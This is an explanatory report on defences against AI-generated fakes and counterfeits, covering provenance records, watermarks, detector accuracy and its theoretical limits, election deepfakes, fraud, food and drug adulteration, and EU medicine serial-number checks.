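A detector that only approved partners can use already combines the two defences, because someone vets the partners before they examine the content. Many specialists want to go much further and link signed records, watermarks and detectors into one system. Others think neither defence addresses the main problem, because most deception succeeds for reasons that have little to do with how convincing the fake is.

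### What each layer catches

The argument for combining techniques was already familiar when NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) surveyed them and concluded that none was a comprehensive solution on its own. For high-stakes work such as election security, NIST suggested defence in depth, which means putting several different barriers in an attacker's way. An image might carry both a sturdy watermark, which is likely to survive as the image moves between platforms, and a signed record, which gives more detail if it arrives intact. NIST thought that most of the techniques might be years away from wide use on phones. Google's Pixel 10 could sign photographs less than a year later, but one model does not amount to wide use.

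Young and colleagues work out how the layers would fit together. When a company's generator makes an image, the company attaches a signed record, stores a copy of the record in a database and hides the copy's reference number in the image as a watermark. If someone posts the image on a site that deletes attached records, a checking tool can still read the number from the pixels, fetch the stored record and compare the hash in it with the file's own. If the hashes match, the check provides as much information as if the site had deleted nothing. If the site has also recompressed the image, the hashes differ, and the check shows only that the picture seems to be a version of a registered one.

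A fingerprint can help when an image has lost both its record and its watermark. It is a short code that, unlike an ordinary hash, stays the same when the image changes slightly. A crude version divides the picture into squares and notes whether each is brighter than average. Four squares with brightness 200, 50, 180 and 70 average 125, so the code is 1010. After recompression the values might be 196, 55, 183 and 66, which still gives 1010. The tool looks for that code in a database. Different pictures can share a code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. Detectors come last, for files that never carried marks, such as the output of open-weight models.

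Young and colleagues count 60 combinations of results that a tool could get from the record, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 give high confidence, and in all of them the tool has found a signed record whose hash matches the file, either attached to the file or through the watermark. The watermark is therefore mainly useful for finding a signed record that is no longer attached to its file. Investigators can treat the weaker results as leads.

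The EU has adopted a narrower kind of layering. Six independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to the marking duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to put both a signed record and an invisible watermark on AI-generated images, audio and video, because in most cases no single marking technique is good enough. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that only Content Credentials fit the code's description of a signed record, though the code does not name them. Plain text can't carry an attached record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. Forensic detection is optional because the drafters judged it too immature. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google,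 Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. All the required layers depend on the generator's developer, so anyone who runs a model that doesn't mark its output avoids them all.

In the earlier example of a million uploads, 10,000 of them fake, suppose that 6,000 of the fakes come from generators that add both a record and a watermark. Suppose also that the record survives on a fifth of those and the watermark on four-fifths, and that the two fail independently. Together the marks expose 5,040 fakes and miss 960, along with all 4,000 fakes from unmarked models. A detector that is right 95% of the time then catches 4,712 of the remaining 4,960, so 248 get through, about half the 500 that would get through if the platform used the detector alone. But the detector still flags 49,500 genuine files, and only about 9% of its flags are now right, down from 16%, because the marks have already removed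 half of the fakes.

### When the layers disagree

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes how to make an "Authenticated Fake", an image whose signed record and watermark contradict each other, without breaking any cryptography. Someone generates an image, opens it in an editing program that supports Content Credentials, and signs a record that mentions only an edit. The standard doesn't require signers to declare that AI made the image, so the forger only has to leave out one field.

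Only a tool that reads both signals can catch this, yet Young and colleagues describe a sequence in which a tool that finds a valid record need not check the watermark. This is reasonable if a company signed the record in its own secure data centre and can vouch for what the record states. It is risky if the record was signed on somebody's laptop, where the owner can make the software sign almost anything. A layered tool already has a watermark reader, so there is little reason to skip the second check.

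The signals can also agree and still mislead. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, imagines a real photograph of a stadium in which 80% of the crowd is cheering for the home team. Rival fans insist the crowd is fake, and one of them uses an AI tool to make a tiny edit to a person in the corner. The tool correctly marks the picture as modified with AI, but a simple checker then reports that it is AI-generated, which seems to prove the rivals right. Young and colleagues want checkers to show which part of the picture changed, next to a thumbnail of the original. That would help viewers who open the details, but not those who have only seen a label in a screenshot.

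### The price of more layers

Even several methods together may not be enough. Young and colleagues expect states and organised criminals to be able to remove or undermine every mark. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* says it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow its own recommendations.

Each layer also costs money. A fingerprint database for video may need an entry for every frame and for the soundtrack, as well as people to review the matches. Erokhin and Komendantova, who also favour layers, point out that more accurate detectors tend to be slower and need more hardware, so a platform that monitors live video would have to run a faster, simpler filter first and send only suspicious clips to the better one. Each company's watermark may need its own reader, so a fact-checker with an unfamiliar image could have to try one reader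 after another. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's guide to the code, reports that signatories must make their watermark readers work together by 2 February 2027.

People can also misread additional signals. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the rest for forensic investigators. That avoids false alarms, but they concede that most files will produce no result until signing is more common. Their public tool would therefore not help with most of the clips people want to check.

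The case for combining defences also applies mainly to files that strangers share online. Arup's employee needed to make one phone call to the right number, and a watermark reader would have added little.

Specialists disagree about which remedies to prioritise. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the effectiveness of five remedies on a seven-point scale. Government regulation, which doesn't involve checking files, scored highest at 5.24, but its lead over watermarking, at 5.20, was well within the margin of error. Technical detection came last at 4.57. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of how well the remedies work.

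### Willing audiences and cheap edits

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known sceptical argument. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 they found no intent to deceive. Campaigns mostly used AI to improve publicity material, and one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out his typed messages.

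For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Many people had already used such methods. In one video, somebody had cut the word "not" from a sentence so that the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appeared to predict victory for Narendra Modi. Researchers call such edits cheap fakes. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the US election, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

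Kapoor and Narayanan explain these numbers by demand. People look for stories that fit what they already believe and are less suspicious of them, so crude fakes work on supporters, and even excellent ones rarely convert opponents. Making fakes cheaper only adds to a supply that competes for the same readers. They think the better remedies are institutional, and that the real problems are political polarisation and the collapse of newspaper revenue. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that people have overestimated AI's influence on results. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the same writers as the Reuters piece, warns that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

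Later evidence about 2024 fits this account. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI changed results in the UK, France, the rest of Europe or the United States. Shaina Raza, a researcher at the Vector Institute, found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding an election that year. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) adds that journalists and ordinary users exposed most of the political fakes, with little help from detection software.

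Cheap fakes are a bigger problem for detectors than for channels. A classifier trained to recognise AI-generated content would find little in the Gandhi clip, because every frame is real. A signed original would at least let a viewer establish that the clip is not the version the broadcaster issued. The argument about demand is a bigger problem for both defences, because someone who likes what a video seems to show has no reason to check it.

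The sceptics' remedies also have problems. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, to limit legal and reputational costs. This suggests that liability does restrain people who can be identified. It also explains the scarcity of deception differently from Kapoor and Narayanan, and gives no reason to expect restraint from anonymous forgers. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* notes that a federal court struck down California's 2024 ban on deceptive deepfakes as a violation of free speech, and that most state penalties are too new for anyone to measure their effect. Corrections often come late. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of an arrested protester, with tears added and her skin darkened. Several news outlets exposed the change, but Adam Rose of Stanford's Starling Lab writes for Poynter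 that millions had already seen the image on X.

### Why fraud is different

Kapoor and Narayanan set scams aside as a different problem, one where a more sophisticated video could be more convincing, though four of their 78 cases were financial scams using faked politicians. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of experts, draws the same line, describing political threats as persuasion and financial ones as extraction. One respondent calls voice-based payment scams "the new phishing".

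The two main sceptical arguments weaken when the aim is theft. Fraud doesn't depend on a willing audience, since a finance clerk doesn't want to believe that he should send $25 million to strangers. Distribution isn't a bottleneck either, because the fraudster needs only one person to answer the phone. Hiring a voice actor is also a less practical alternative to synthetic audio. A few hundred dollars is little to spend on a clip that a million voters may see, but it would wipe out the profit on many scam calls, and few actors could imitate a stranger's grandson.

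Raza agrees with the sceptics about elections but wants better-targeted detectors. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, 71% dealt with videos of public figures. Most of the rest dealt with audio, almost always finished recordings, and none focused on spotting a fake during a live call. But the harm came largely from cloned voices and fake sexual images. Neither defence suits the images well, because they can humiliate someone even when everyone knows they are fake.

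The sceptics make a fair point that ordinary scams still seem to cause most of the damage from fraud, judging by the FBI's figures. Payment rules would work against scams with or without AI. If Arup had required approval from a colleague who had not been on the call, or its bank had held first payments to new accounts for a few days, the company would have had more time to discover the fraud, however good the video was. Firms resist such delays because they also hold up honest payments.

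The political evidence is also getting old. By April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described far more fakes than in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that better tools would change little, and noted that similar fears after the release of new language models in 2019 and 2023 did not come true. The rise in volume doesn't show that fakes persuaded voters. They may have done so without a documented case, because a shift of half a percentage point would be almost impossible to trace to one video. Raza's closest counterexample is a faked audio recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, which spread in September 2023 during the media silence before the vote, when corrections were hardest to publish.

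### Five questions that divide the four positions

- Can detectors keep up as generators improve, or will they mostly catch yesterday's fakes?
- Do authenticators vet their members honestly and carefully enough for a credential to mean much?
- Does a record of origin stay with an item when people copy, crop and forward it?
- Do people who see a credential or a warning change what they believe, share or pay for?
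- Who loses when trust depends on credentials that some honest people cannot get or dare not use?

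## Can detectors keep up with better fakes?

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves an upper limit on the performance of any detector judging a single text. The limit applies to the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of how well a detector separates two groups. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

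The ceiling depends on how far the generator's output differs from genuine material, which the proof measures by total variation distance (TV). Suppose only four sentences were possible. People write them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a machine writes them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of sentences, between the chance that a person writes one in the set and the chance that the machine does. Here it is 0.2, which is the difference for the last two sentences, since the machine writes one of them 50% of the time and people do so 30% of the time.

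At any cut-off a detector flags some set of sentences, so the share of fakes it catches can't exceed the share of genuine items it wrongly flags by more than TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human sentences, it catches at most 21% of the machine's. Plotting this limit for every possible false-positive rate gives a line, and the area under the line is the highest possible AUROC:

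1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. The best possible detector for the four sentences reaches only about 0.61, because the ceiling is not always attainable. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A perfect imitation has a TV of 0, so the ceiling is 0.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one item to check. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's, which again gives a TV of 0.2. A detector that looks for the phrase in one post has an AUROC of 0.6. Over 100 posts, the bot uses the phrase in about 60 and the person in about 40, and a detector that counts those posts has an AUROC above 0.99. They proved that this approach works for any gap,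 however small, because the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

The two results are compatible because the ceiling applies to a single text, while the reply assumes a collection of items from the same source. The reply's ideal detector also knows how likely people and the machine each are to produce any given text. A platform examining a thousand posts from one account comes close to meeting these conditions, but a teacher with one essay or a clerk on one video call does not. Like many short texts, one long text makes detection easier because it contains more word choices. The ceiling also barely limits detection of watermarked text, because a watermark can push TV close to 1 by making the machine's output distinctive.

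The theorems don't give the total variation distance between real photographs or essays and the output of today's generators, so only measurement can show whether that distance is shrinking.

### Text

The gap is still very wide for text that comes straight from a language model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers asked for a verdict, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts that people had certainly written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. By the reasoning above, those error rates are possible only if the TV between these two bodies of text is at least about 0.97.

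One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. The detectors may also have seen the public collections in training, but their accuracy on 200 stories that postdate their training was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. General-purpose models have also become better at detecting AI prose as their own writing has improved. On a smaller sample, they correctly told human prose from AI prose 55% of the time in 2024 (GPT-4o), 75% in 2025 (GPT-5.2) and 94% in late 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2).

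Outside researchers have also found that the best commercial detectors do well. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 passages of six kinds, from news to restaurant reviews. Only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The open-source tool wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's research brief on the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

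Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, while each missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text, according to The Decoder. Zero errors in 495 is a good result, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% would achieve it about one time in twelve. A university that checked 20,000 honest essays a year with such a detector would wrongly flag about 100. The choice of product matters even more. In an Authors Guild test on human writing, some detectors made no mistakes and others got every text wrong.

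Short passages are harder to classify, as the theory predicts. Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas works, reports that all three commercial tools lost accuracy below 50 words. Pangram lost the least accuracy. Its error rates on short texts generally stayed under 1%, though it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews that one Google model had written, according to The Decoder.

Deliberate rewriting makes detectors miss far more AI-written text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 642 published abstracts in three ways, from polishing the prose to writing a new abstract from the article. Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts and GPTZero about 15%. They then ran everything through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors, and both detectors missed at least 96%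 of the AI-written material.

Karr and colleagues tried only one humanizer and did not check whether it changed the abstracts' meaning. In Jabarian and Imas's test a year earlier, humanizers worked much better against GPTZero and Originality.ai than against Pangram, so the outcome probably depends on the tool and on the detector's version. Epoch AI found that detection rates also dropped when a model received samples of an author's writing and copied the style. Sadasivan and colleagues had predicted this, because text from a model that imitates people more closely has a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text.

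Karr and colleagues also found that neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–15, but when a model improved only the prose of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A researcher who polishes her own work with AI is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write everything and pays for a humanizer. Pangram also flagged 15% of the originals from 2023–25, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI.

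One problem is that "AI-written" has no agreed definition. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram called AI, GPTZero called 108 human, even with its "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but the rates rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted as AI.

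### From the laboratory to social media

Image, video and audio detectors have a worse record outside the laboratory. The standard demonstration is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested published detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged this material as possibly fake during 2024. It came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages. The paper compared the detectors' scores on this material with their scores on their own test data.

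| | Published detector, own test data (AUROC) | Same detector, 2024 material (AUROC) | Best commercial detector, 2024 material (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 82% |

The table shows, for each medium, the published detector that did best on the 2024 material. Others did worse, and one audio detector fell from a near-perfect score to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. With background music, which forgers often add, the share of fake audio that went undetected rose by 26 percentage points.

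The commercial audio detectors' score is probably too high, because such detectors helped decide which clips were labelled fake. When no original recording could settle the question, Chandra and colleagues labelled a clip fake only if a listener heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. They estimate that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, but they infer this from how often their own labellers agreed and did not test analysts separately.

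Those 2024 fakes are still hard to detect. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) presents a system that its developers keep updating. On the video clips, it reached an AUROC of 0.82, slightly above the best commercial detector's 0.79 in the original test, but its accuracy was lower, at 73% compared with 78%.

### Images in 2026

Most older image detectors fail on images from newer generators. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 253,200 images, half real and half from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. It first tested 15 published detectors as their developers had released them. Most scored close to 50%, and three caught at most two fakes in a thousand.

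Retraining helped a lot. After training on 12,660 of the images, the best detector, which the team designed, classified 88.5% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy was 70% and 68% on two recent collections gathered by other researchers, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

Some detectors hold up better. FOX, the detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), has a mean AUROC of 0.96 across 33 generators and 0.93 on the 14 that appeared after December 2024. This small drop weakens the claim that every detector is already out of date when it is released. But most of the test images were probably cleaner than the ones people see in a news feed.

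*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case with 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, most of them in connection with news events and false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. A human reviewer confirmed each label from evidence such as the creator's admission or the unedited original. Ten specialised image detectors scored between 50% and 67% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs recognised as real. One of them had averaged 95% on eight earlier collections but scored 61% on this one.

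General-purpose models did better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 79%, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. If 1% of the images on a platform were fake, about 28% of the images it flagged would be fake. Newer models may beat it, because it was not the strongest model available by the end of 2026 and Yu and colleagues ran it with little reasoning.

These models partly use facts about the world to spot fakes. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign burning because the sign had survived that wildfire. On posts where the image came with other material, Gemini caught 78% of the fakes when given the whole post, but 60% when given only the cropped picture. The other material sometimes included a generator's visible watermark or a caption that didn't fit the facts. A forger can crop out a watermark, but it is harder to drop the false claim, because the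 claim is what makes the picture worth sharing.

In 17 of 20 pairs of original and slightly edited photographs, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from the photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. No system accepted the original of that photograph and rejected the edit.

### Video and voices in 2026

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on fakes made from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. To imitate a forger who starts from a real news picture, the researchers gave the first frame of each clip to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. Seven conventional detectors that had scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public collections averaged between 0.44 and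 0.57 on this one.

When Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a clip as it spreads on social media, the average share of fakes caught by five configurations of video detectors fell from 46% to 1.4%. Real platforms may do less damage than the simulation, but detectors could catch far more than 1.4% of fakes and still be useless.

The audio results look contradictory. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a report by a company that sells audio detection, summarises a test in which eleven academic detectors tried to spot deepfakes from social media in 14 languages. Their equal error rates ran from 40% to 50%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the false positive and false negative rates are equal, so 50% is guessing. The companion paper, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), reports three errors in 4,524 files, an accuracy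 of 99.93%, on a leaderboard whose organisers keep the answers private.

Both can be true, because the academic detectors learned from older recordings, while the company's detector is new and much better resourced. They were also tested on different material, and nobody seems to have run the company's detector on the 14-language clips. Another test suggests that such differences matter for telephone fraud. Its organisers played real and fake speech through a loudspeaker and recorded it again, and the untuned detectors had equal error rates between 38% and 56%, so a bank shouldn't assume that 99.93% will carry over to a call on speakerphone.

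### How people compare

Without help, people are only slightly better than chance at telling fakes from real content. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a margin of error that included 50%. Accuracy was 53% for images, 57% for video, 62% for audio and 52% for text. Training and other help raised the average to about 65%. Many of the experiments used older fakes, so people may do worse against current ones.

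More recent results are mixed. Neural Defend's paper cites a finding that listeners identify about 69% of current synthetic speech. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 69% of the clips from open-source generators but 53% of those from commercial ones. They recognised 41% of the clips from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator.

A good detector is far better than a human reader at spotting plain AI text, but detectors may add little protection against the fake videos that fool people. Liang and colleagues selected 633 generated clips that all five reviewers had taken for real. On these clips, the seven conventional detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.475, and Gemini, which had been one of the stronger systems, reached a balanced accuracy of 55%.

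### Attacks, and trust in good detectors

Except in the humanizer tests, nobody was trying to beat the detectors behind these figures. Microsoft's rough guess of 95% accuracy also applies only when nobody is trying to evade detection. For off-the-shelf image detectors, Young and colleagues cite a precision below 70% on difficult collections, so more than 30% of the flags were wrong. That share would rise on a platform where fakes are rare.

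Young and colleagues also cite research in which deliberate attacks often cut the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and sometimes below 30%, when detectors were set to keep false alarms rare. In Microsoft's experiments, retraining on images from an attack cut the attackers' success rate from 41% to 2%. A different attack would succeed more often at first, and defenders would have to see it before they could train against it.

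The risk of trusting a good detector too much is clearest with text. A university that has seen Pangram clear hundreds of honest essays without a false flag has good reason to trust its flags. But it may wrongly treat a pass as equally strong evidence that a student wrote the essay, which helps students who use humanizers to disguise AI text.

### Melamine and heparin

The same thing has happened to chemical tests that were accurate for decades. In 2008, Chinese investigators found that suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical found in plastics, to hide it. Dairies paid for protein but measured nitrogen, which is easy to measure and makes up about 16% of milk protein. The laboratory multiplied the nitrogen result by 6.38 to get the protein content.

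A protein test that measures nitrogen reads one gram of melamine as about 4.25 grams of protein, because melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight. If a supplier adds a litre of water to four litres of milk with 3% protein, the protein falls to 2.4%, but about 1.4 grams of melamine per litre brings the reading back up to 3%. The test measured nitrogen correctly. The melamine caused kidney stones, making nearly 300,000 infants ill and killing at least six.

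Laboratories still use the nitrogen test for ordinary milk. Regulators added tests for melamine itself, which separate the milk's ingredients and identify each by the mass of its molecules and their fragments. China also limited melamine in infant formula to one milligram per kilogram. The added tests catch melamine but no other nitrogen-rich additive. A more general remedy is to add an acid that makes the protein clump, filter out the clumps and measure only their nitrogen, since melamine stays in the liquid.

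Heparin, a blood thinner, comes from pig intestines. In early 2008 American patients, many of them on dialysis, had sudden severe reactions to it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of dozens of deaths. The official assay measured how well a sample stopped sheep plasma from clotting. Someone in the supply chain in China had apparently mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap modified form of a substance from animal cartilage. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate also slows clotting, so the adulterated drug passed the assay.

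Investigators found the contaminant by comparing bad batches with good ones on more powerful instruments. Nuclear magnetic resonance puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the frequencies at which its hydrogen atoms respond, which vary depending on the atoms around each one. Contaminated heparin showed a signal that pure heparin doesn't have. Capillary electrophoresis pulls molecules through a thin tube with an electric field, and the contaminant moved at a different speed because it carries more charge. The FDA published both methods in March 2008, and within months the US Pharmacopeia, which sets the official tests for American medicines, added them to its heparin standard. In 2009 the Pharmacopeia also replaced the sheep-plasma assay with one that measures heparin's effect on a particular clotting enzyme.

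To pass all of these tests, a forger needs a molecule with heparin's structure as well as its effects, which is close to making real heparin. No test of a video can be that complete, because it can examine only the file and not the event the file shows.

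## Do serial numbers keep fake medicines out of pharmacies?

Serialization gives each medicine pack its own number, which a pharmacist can check against a database. This guards against someone slipping a pack into the supply chain between the factory and the pharmacy. It would not have exposed the contaminated heparin that reached American patients in 2008, because the heparin came in its manufacturer's own packaging and the serial numbers would have been genuine.

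The European Union has required serial numbers on most prescription medicines since February 2019, under the 2011 Falsified Medicines Directive. Pharmacies there now check these numbers billions of times a year, so the scheme is a good test of what a trusted channel can do.

### One pack's journey

When a manufacturer packs blood-pressure tablets, it prints a square barcode on the box. According to PSI's *Falsified Medicines Directive* (2023), a guide from the Irish pharmacy regulator, the barcode contains a product code, a batch number, an expiry date and a serial number. EU rules require the serial number to be random enough that a forger has less than one chance in 10,000 of guessing a valid one. The manufacturer also closes the box with an anti-tampering device, such as a glued flap that tears when someone opens it.

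The manufacturer then uploads the barcode's contents to a central hub. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), a non-profit governed by the industry's trade associations, runs the hub and passes the data to the national database of the country where the pack will be sold. The serial number now has the status "active".

The pack travels to a wholesaler, who can scan it to check whether its number is active in the database. The scan doesn't change the database. Wholesalers don't have to verify packs that come straight from the manufacturer or from a wholesaler the manufacturer has designated.

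At the pharmacy, the pharmacist checks the seal and scans the box in a mode that both verifies the serial number and marks it as used, which is officially called decommissioning. If anyone tries to check out the same number again, the database raises an alert. Mac Namee (2023) explains in *FMD in Ireland* that pharmacists there have ten days to reverse this step. He also warns that with some software, staff can choose the wrong mode by accident and only verify a pack they meant to mark as used.

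### Five frauds

| What the criminal does | What happens at the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Invents a number | Alert, because the database has no such number |
| Reuses the box or number of a pack already dispensed | Alert, because the number is marked as used |
| Copies the number of a pack not yet dispensed | The first pack scanned passes, and any later one raises an alert |
| Opens an undispensed pack, swaps the contents and reseals it | The number passes, so only the seal can give the fraud away |
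| Sells through a website or dealer outside the system | Nobody scans the pack |

Suppose a forger copies the number from one genuine box on a wholesaler's shelf and prints it on 1,000 fakes. All of them would pass a wholesaler's verification scan, because that scan leaves the number active. At pharmacies, the first of the 1,001 boxes to be scanned passes and the other 1,000 raise alerts. The genuine box will probably be among those 1,000, and nothing in the database distinguishes it from the fakes. Still, the forger gets at most one fake past pharmacists for each number he copies, so a large fraud needs many different active numbers.

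One source of active serial numbers is packs that pharmacists never mark as used. *EMVO and EMVS Update* (Queirós) gives a decommissioning rate of 90.01% for December 2025. In *European Medicines Verification Organisation*, EMVO's general manager, Mjaanes (2025), puts the total at 10 billion packs a year. If the rate is a share of packs dispensed, about a billion packs a year leave the pharmacy with their numbers still active. A fake with one of those numbers would pass the check until the expiry date, and no genuine pack would be scanned later to trigger an alert. A criminal can't tell which empty boxes have active numbers, but a dishonest employee can check them with a pharmacy scanner.

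*Authentication Based Solutions to Counterfeiting of Manufactured Goods* (2015) proposes that manufacturers put a second code inside each sealed pack. The number on the outside works like a username, which anyone can read, and the code inside works like a password. The buyer would send both to the manufacturer. A forger could no longer copy a pack without opening it. He could still buy one pack and copy both codes, but the manufacturer would notice when hundreds of people sent in the same pair. He could also print his own web address on the fakes, so that buyers sent their codes to him.

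Changing a signed file invalidates its digital signature, but a medicine box keeps its serial number when someone refills it. Only the seal ties the number to the tablets, and the EU has set no precise requirements for the seal's design. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), a report on how the directive is working, acknowledges that this lack of detail can make the seal less effective. It also describes a colon-cancer medicine that thieves stole from hospitals, tampered with and fed back into the legal supply chain under false credentials. Authorised wholesalers were among those who distributed it.

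### Millions of alerts, few fakes

Queirós reports that the system covers 31 countries and handles about 14 billion transactions a year. Greece joined in 2025 and Italy in 2026. The alert rate in December 2025 was 0.08%.

PSI defines the alert rate as the alerts that pharmacies, hospitals and wholesalers trigger, as a percentage of their scans, so it doesn't measure the share of medicines that are fake or even suspicious. If EMVO counts the same way, 0.08% of 14 billion is 11.2 million alerts a year, or about 31,000 a day. That may be too high, because the 14 billion may include manufacturers' own transactions. Applying the rate to the roughly nine billion packs that pharmacists mark as used gives about 7 million alerts a year.

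Very few alerts lead to a fake. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, told the Commission of 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines since 2019. Mac Namee gives a European alert rate of 0.17% in 2023 and more than 10 billion transactions in 2022, which suggests about 17 million alerts a year. One case can involve many packs, but even if each of the 11 cases had set off 1,000 alerts, they would account for fewer than one in 1,500 of a single year's alerts.

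The 11 cases are an undercount, though nobody knows by how much. They cover only medicines that the EU authorises centrally, and national regulators handle the rest. Countries also differ in what they count as a confirmed case, and the Commission accepts that some fakes may have gone unnoticed.

This is the base-rate problem again. Fake packs are so rare in European pharmacies that nearly all the alerts are false, even with an error rate of only 0.08%. That rate is excellent by the standards of media detection. Gemini, the best system in the test on images that had circulated online, wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs, 20 times the rate for packs. The pharmacist has one advantage over a moderator looking at a flagged video, because somebody can usually find the cause of a false alert. The manufacturer may have uploaded the wrong data, the scanner may have misread the code, or a colleague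 may already have checked out the pack. In Ireland in 2023, a common cause was one pharmacy borrowing a pack that another had already marked as used.

In the system's early days, there were too many alerts to investigate. RAPS's *40% of manufacturers fail to connect* reports a false-alert rate of 3%. EMVO warned that up to 2,000 products might run short if pharmacists held back every pack that raised an alert, and advised them to dispense those packs anyway. It wanted the alert rate to fall at least a hundredfold before regulators enforced the rules. Until then, a fake that set off an alert could still have reached a patient if its box looked right.

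Six countries still let pharmacists dispense such packs in March 2024. False alerts also discouraged scanning. Some pharmacists told the Commission's consultants that they skipped the checkout scan because alerts held up the queue and annoyed patients. In September 2023, 26% of packs left pharmacies without that scan.

The national figures show that this can improve. Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish system, reports an alert rate of about 0.01% in 2025. Finland makes about 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, so it gets around 45 alerts, few enough to investigate each one. Since 30 May 2022, Irish pharmacists have had to rule out falsification before supplying a flagged pack. A year later, the alert rate there had settled at about 0.05%, or one alert per 2,000 packs.

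### What the Commission could and could not conclude

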